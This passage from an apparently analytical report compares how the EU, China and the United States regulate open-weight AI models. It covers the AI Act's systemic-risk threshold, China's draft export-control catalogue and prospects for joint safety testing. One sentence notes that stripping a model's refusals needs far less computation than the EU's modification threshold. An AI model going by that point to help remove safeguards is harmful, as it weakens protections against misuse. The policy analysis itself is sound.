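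To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it requires a separate commercial agreement for particular uses, or restricts use once the number of users passes a limit. Ergo and Kimi K3 probably don't qualify, because large hosts need a separate agreement with Amazon or Moonshot. DeepSeek's R1, which uses the MIT licence, is much more likely to qualify.

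The exemption ends when a model poses what the act calls systemic risk, meaning that its abilities or reach could cause serious harm across the EU, for example by helping people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. The exemption mostly covers duties to share information, and publishing a model already shares much of it. But publishing the weights doesn't show whether someone could use the model to attack a hospital, so the developer still has to test for that.

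The act presumes systemic risk when training has taken more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Ergo would have reached this after training on about 30 trillion tokens, which is within the range some developers have reported. By the same rule of thumb, DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of that many calculations. A developer above the threshold may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or its reach, for example if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to models it should consider.

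Once a model falls into this category, developers of open and closed models have the same additional duties. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The act's preamble says early notice matters especially for models due for open release, because the rules are harder to enforce afterwards.

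These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, delayed the act's rules for high-risk uses of AI but not those for general-purpose models.

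The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order can't remove private copies of published weights, so much of the EU's power over open models depends on the developer testing them properly before publication.

The threshold of 10²⁵ calculations is also an imprecise measure of danger. As training becomes more efficient, a new model below the threshold can be more dangerous than an older one above it, though the Commission can change the threshold without a new law. The rules can also miss altered copies. Under the 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computation than that.

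### Why China has allowed open release

China's government controls information closely but tolerates models that anyone can alter. Cheung and Wang attribute this partly to a shortage of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent as much as the United States, which put it about two years behind. If a Chinese company publishes its model, developers elsewhere can improve it with their own computers. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their products to the published weights, which helps them compete with Nvidia even though, by Liang's account, it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's.

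Open weights also suit the Chinese government's security needs, because ministries, banks and the army can run an open model offline and train it on classified data. A closed Chinese model would keep the data in the country, but its developer could still withdraw the model.

The Chinese government offers open models to poorer countries as a form of help. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries that adopt China's models will naturally accept the technical standards and rules that come with them.

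Companies also have commercial reasons to publish their models. Li Zixuan, a director at Z.ai, said that the company has to be open to enter the American market because people there won't accept a Chinese company's API. ByteDance, however, keeps its Doubao models closed.

Webster considers what might lead the Chinese government to restrict open release. He doubts that it fears dissidents with open models, because they would still need to reach the public through platforms that verify identities and monitor users. He thinks a cyberattack is more likely to change policy, especially if a Chinese model caused a disaster abroad and other countries blamed China. A demonstration that a model could help someone make a new pathogen might also change policy, though the government could require better safeguards and still allow publication.

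An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that the largest models add little danger because few people have enough computing power to threaten China with them. The United States has enough, but it already has stronger models. The argument is reasonable for rival governments but less reassuring when applied to criminals, since a group that can rent ten chips can run a copy of Kimi K3.

The Chinese government may also feel it has time to react. American companies usually develop a new capability about six months before Chinese open models have it, so Chinese officials can watch for trouble and block the next Chinese release. That works only if the trouble becomes visible within those months. Officials would get less warning if American companies kept their strongest models for internal use, or if a slow project such as developing a pathogen caused no harm until after the Chinese models were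 public.

### From proposals for tiers to a draft rule

Some Chinese scholars want the rules to depend on how sensitive a model is. In May 2026, at a discussion held by the intellectual property division of the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers would register basic open models with the government. More advanced models would need a security assessment and be subject to export controls. Developers would generally not publish the models most important to national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, has called for a ban on publishing any model whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find flaws in computer systems. Taken literally, her ban would cover most good programming models.

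These were academic proposals, but the Ministry of Commerce was also considering restrictions. In early July, Reuters reported that the ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. According to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), the options included barring public release. Cheung and Wang report that officials at the meetings also suggested treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

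China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies to it (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern medicine and solar power.

The draft would prohibit the export of models trained on China's "core data", a legal category for the data most important to national security. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban also covers AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence and core government work. The draft would also prohibit the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. The ministry's explanation, reproduced in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), is that such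 technology could threaten national security if criminals or other private groups obtained it.

Other models would need an export licence. 荣 (2026) explains in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that a large model's core technology is restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions: it was trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, it has at least 2 trillion weights, or it is among the world's ten most capable models. Kimi K3 meets the condition on weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion weights, but 荣 considers it one of the top ten. A model trained on "important data", a less sensitive category than core data, would need a licence whatever its size.

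The ranking condition adapts to progress because a model can leave the top ten as better ones appear. Officials also have to choose which ranking to use, and a model can do better on general ability than on hacking, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did.

Protecting valuable technology was another motive. 荣 connects the draft with Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China and moved to Singapore in 2025. Meta then agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion, but the Chinese government prohibited the sale in April 2026. The interim rules announced with the draft require companies to register before a foreign owner takes control of a listed technology.

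### What the draft means for published weights

Under the draft, the rules for a restricted model depend on how its developer provides it to people abroad. The table follows the ministry's explanation, as the news agency Xinhua reported it in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026).

| How people abroad get a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| The weights are already public | Outside the controls |
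| The developer publishes new weights | An export, but eligible for an automatic licence |
| The developer installs a private copy on a customer's machines | An export that needs a licence |
| The developer runs it on its own cloud abroad | An export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| Customers use it through an API, website or app | Not an export of the model |

The ministry says the automatic licence would let developers export almost as soon as they report. So the draft would not stop Moonshot from publishing a successor to Kimi K3, and it could make publishing a model easier than selling it privately. 荣 notes that Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, a closed model with more than 2 trillion weights, can't use the exemption for public technology. To install ERNIE in a foreign bank's data centre, Baidu would need a licence that the government could refuse, but it could apply for an automatic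 one to publish the same weights worldwide.

This makes sense if the government mainly wants to stop valuable technology from leaving through private deals while keeping the international benefits of open release. It makes much less sense as protection against misuse, because the bank is a known customer, whereas anyone can download a public model.

The prohibited list could be more serious for open models, since an automatic licence wouldn't help a developer whose technology China had banned from export. The catalogue bans technology for generating malicious code but only restricts technology for finding vulnerabilities. A strong general model can do both. If officials decided that the ban covered such a model's weights, they could stop its publication without changing the catalogue again. The ministry's emphasis on supporting open source suggests that officials don't currently intend to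 read the ban so broadly.

The public could comment on the draft rule until 15 November, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. In the meantime, companies must register the relevant exports, including those already under way. They must state the recipient, destination, purpose and expected value on the form, which is difficult for a developer that gives its model to everybody.

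Developers have still managed to release open models. 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, then completed open releases and foreign licensing. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights appeared about two weeks later, although the model has well over 2 trillion weights.

CNAS, a Washington think tank, later described the draft as a possible shift away from China's support for open weights. That seems premature as a description of current policy, but the draft would create a licensing system that the government could tighten quickly. After a major attack, worried officials could end automatic licences for the largest models or require a security test before licensing them, and developers would already be used to reporting their releases.

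### When one country restricts and another publishes

If the United States alone restricted the publication of open models, the strongest ones would stay available because they come from China. American developers would publish less, but people who wanted a dangerous ability could wait for a Chinese model or use a model already in circulation. An American ban on hosting and using those models would mainly affect careless users and ordinary businesses in the United States.

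China's choice would make more difference. By Raschka's December estimates, Amazon's Ergo is 84 days further behind the closed frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese companies stopped publishing new models and Ergo's lag was typical of American open models, new abilities would reach the public about 84 days later than they do now. Defenders could use the extra time to fix software flaws, but it would be too short to develop a vaccine. The Chinese models already public would stay available.

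Europe can lose legal access to an open model while the danger from it stays the same. In 2024, Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 models that could interpret images gave no rights to companies or individuals based in the EU. People elsewhere could still download the weights, as could Europeans willing to ignore the licence.

For a restriction to last, then, the United States and China would both have to apply something similar, and other countries with capable developers would eventually have to join them. Their laws wouldn't have to be identical. It would mostly be enough to require developers to pass a shared test for a few severe dangers before uploading the weights. 玉渊谭天 argues that testing a model costs far less than training one, so research institutes and governments without leading AI companies can check its safety. If so, neither country would have to rely on the other's claims about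 a published model. Tests on unreleased models would be harder to verify, because a company would have to show its weights to a rival country's testers or trust someone else to examine them.

American and Chinese officials have not publicly agreed on anything like this. The Reuters report *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) says the two countries have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they also set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

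An incident channel between the United States and China could help if a published model started causing damage in both countries, since each might have evidence the other lacked. MacCarthy wants the two governments to cooperate on preventing such incidents, and notes that they already work together against child abuse networks and online scam centres. He argues that the United States weakened its position by excluding open models from its review, since China would have more reason to agree on common safety checks if Chinese models had to pass American checks.

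China may see less to gain from a joint limit on open release. Its companies attract users and investment by publishing their models, while the leading American companies earn most of their money from closed ones. A limit would therefore hurt Chinese companies more, unless it covered only a few very dangerous abilities or the United States offered something in return. Chinese officials might ask the United States to loosen its chip restrictions, which American officials regard as their main way of slowing China down.

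### The three policies side by side

The table leaves out the separate rules on chips.

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit sought | Choice for businesses and researchers; American models as world standards | Research, innovation and economic growth | Self-reliance, better domestic chips and influence abroad |
| Harm feared | Cyberattacks, biological weapons and copying by Chinese rivals | Serious harm across the EU; breaches of copyright | Attacks on state systems and the loss of valuable technology |
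| Threshold for action | No federal threshold for open models; 10²⁶ calculations in California | 10²⁵ calculations, or designation by the Commission | In the draft, 10²⁶ calculations, 2 trillion weights, a top-ten ranking or sensitive training data |
| Instrument | Government tests without automatic consequences; state disclosure laws | Compulsory testing and risk reduction, with fines | Registration now; export licences if the draft becomes final, usually automatic for open releases |
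| What could change the policy | A major attack, a new law or further anger over distillation | A new threshold or a decision to designate more models | A serious incident, or an end to automatic licences |

A single model can fall under very different rules. Suppose a company publishes a model with one trillion weights, trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and ranked fifteenth in the world. In the EU, the company would have to test it for systemic risks and reduce them. California's act wouldn't apply. If the company were Chinese and had used no sensitive data, the draft's licensing rules for large models probably wouldn't apply.
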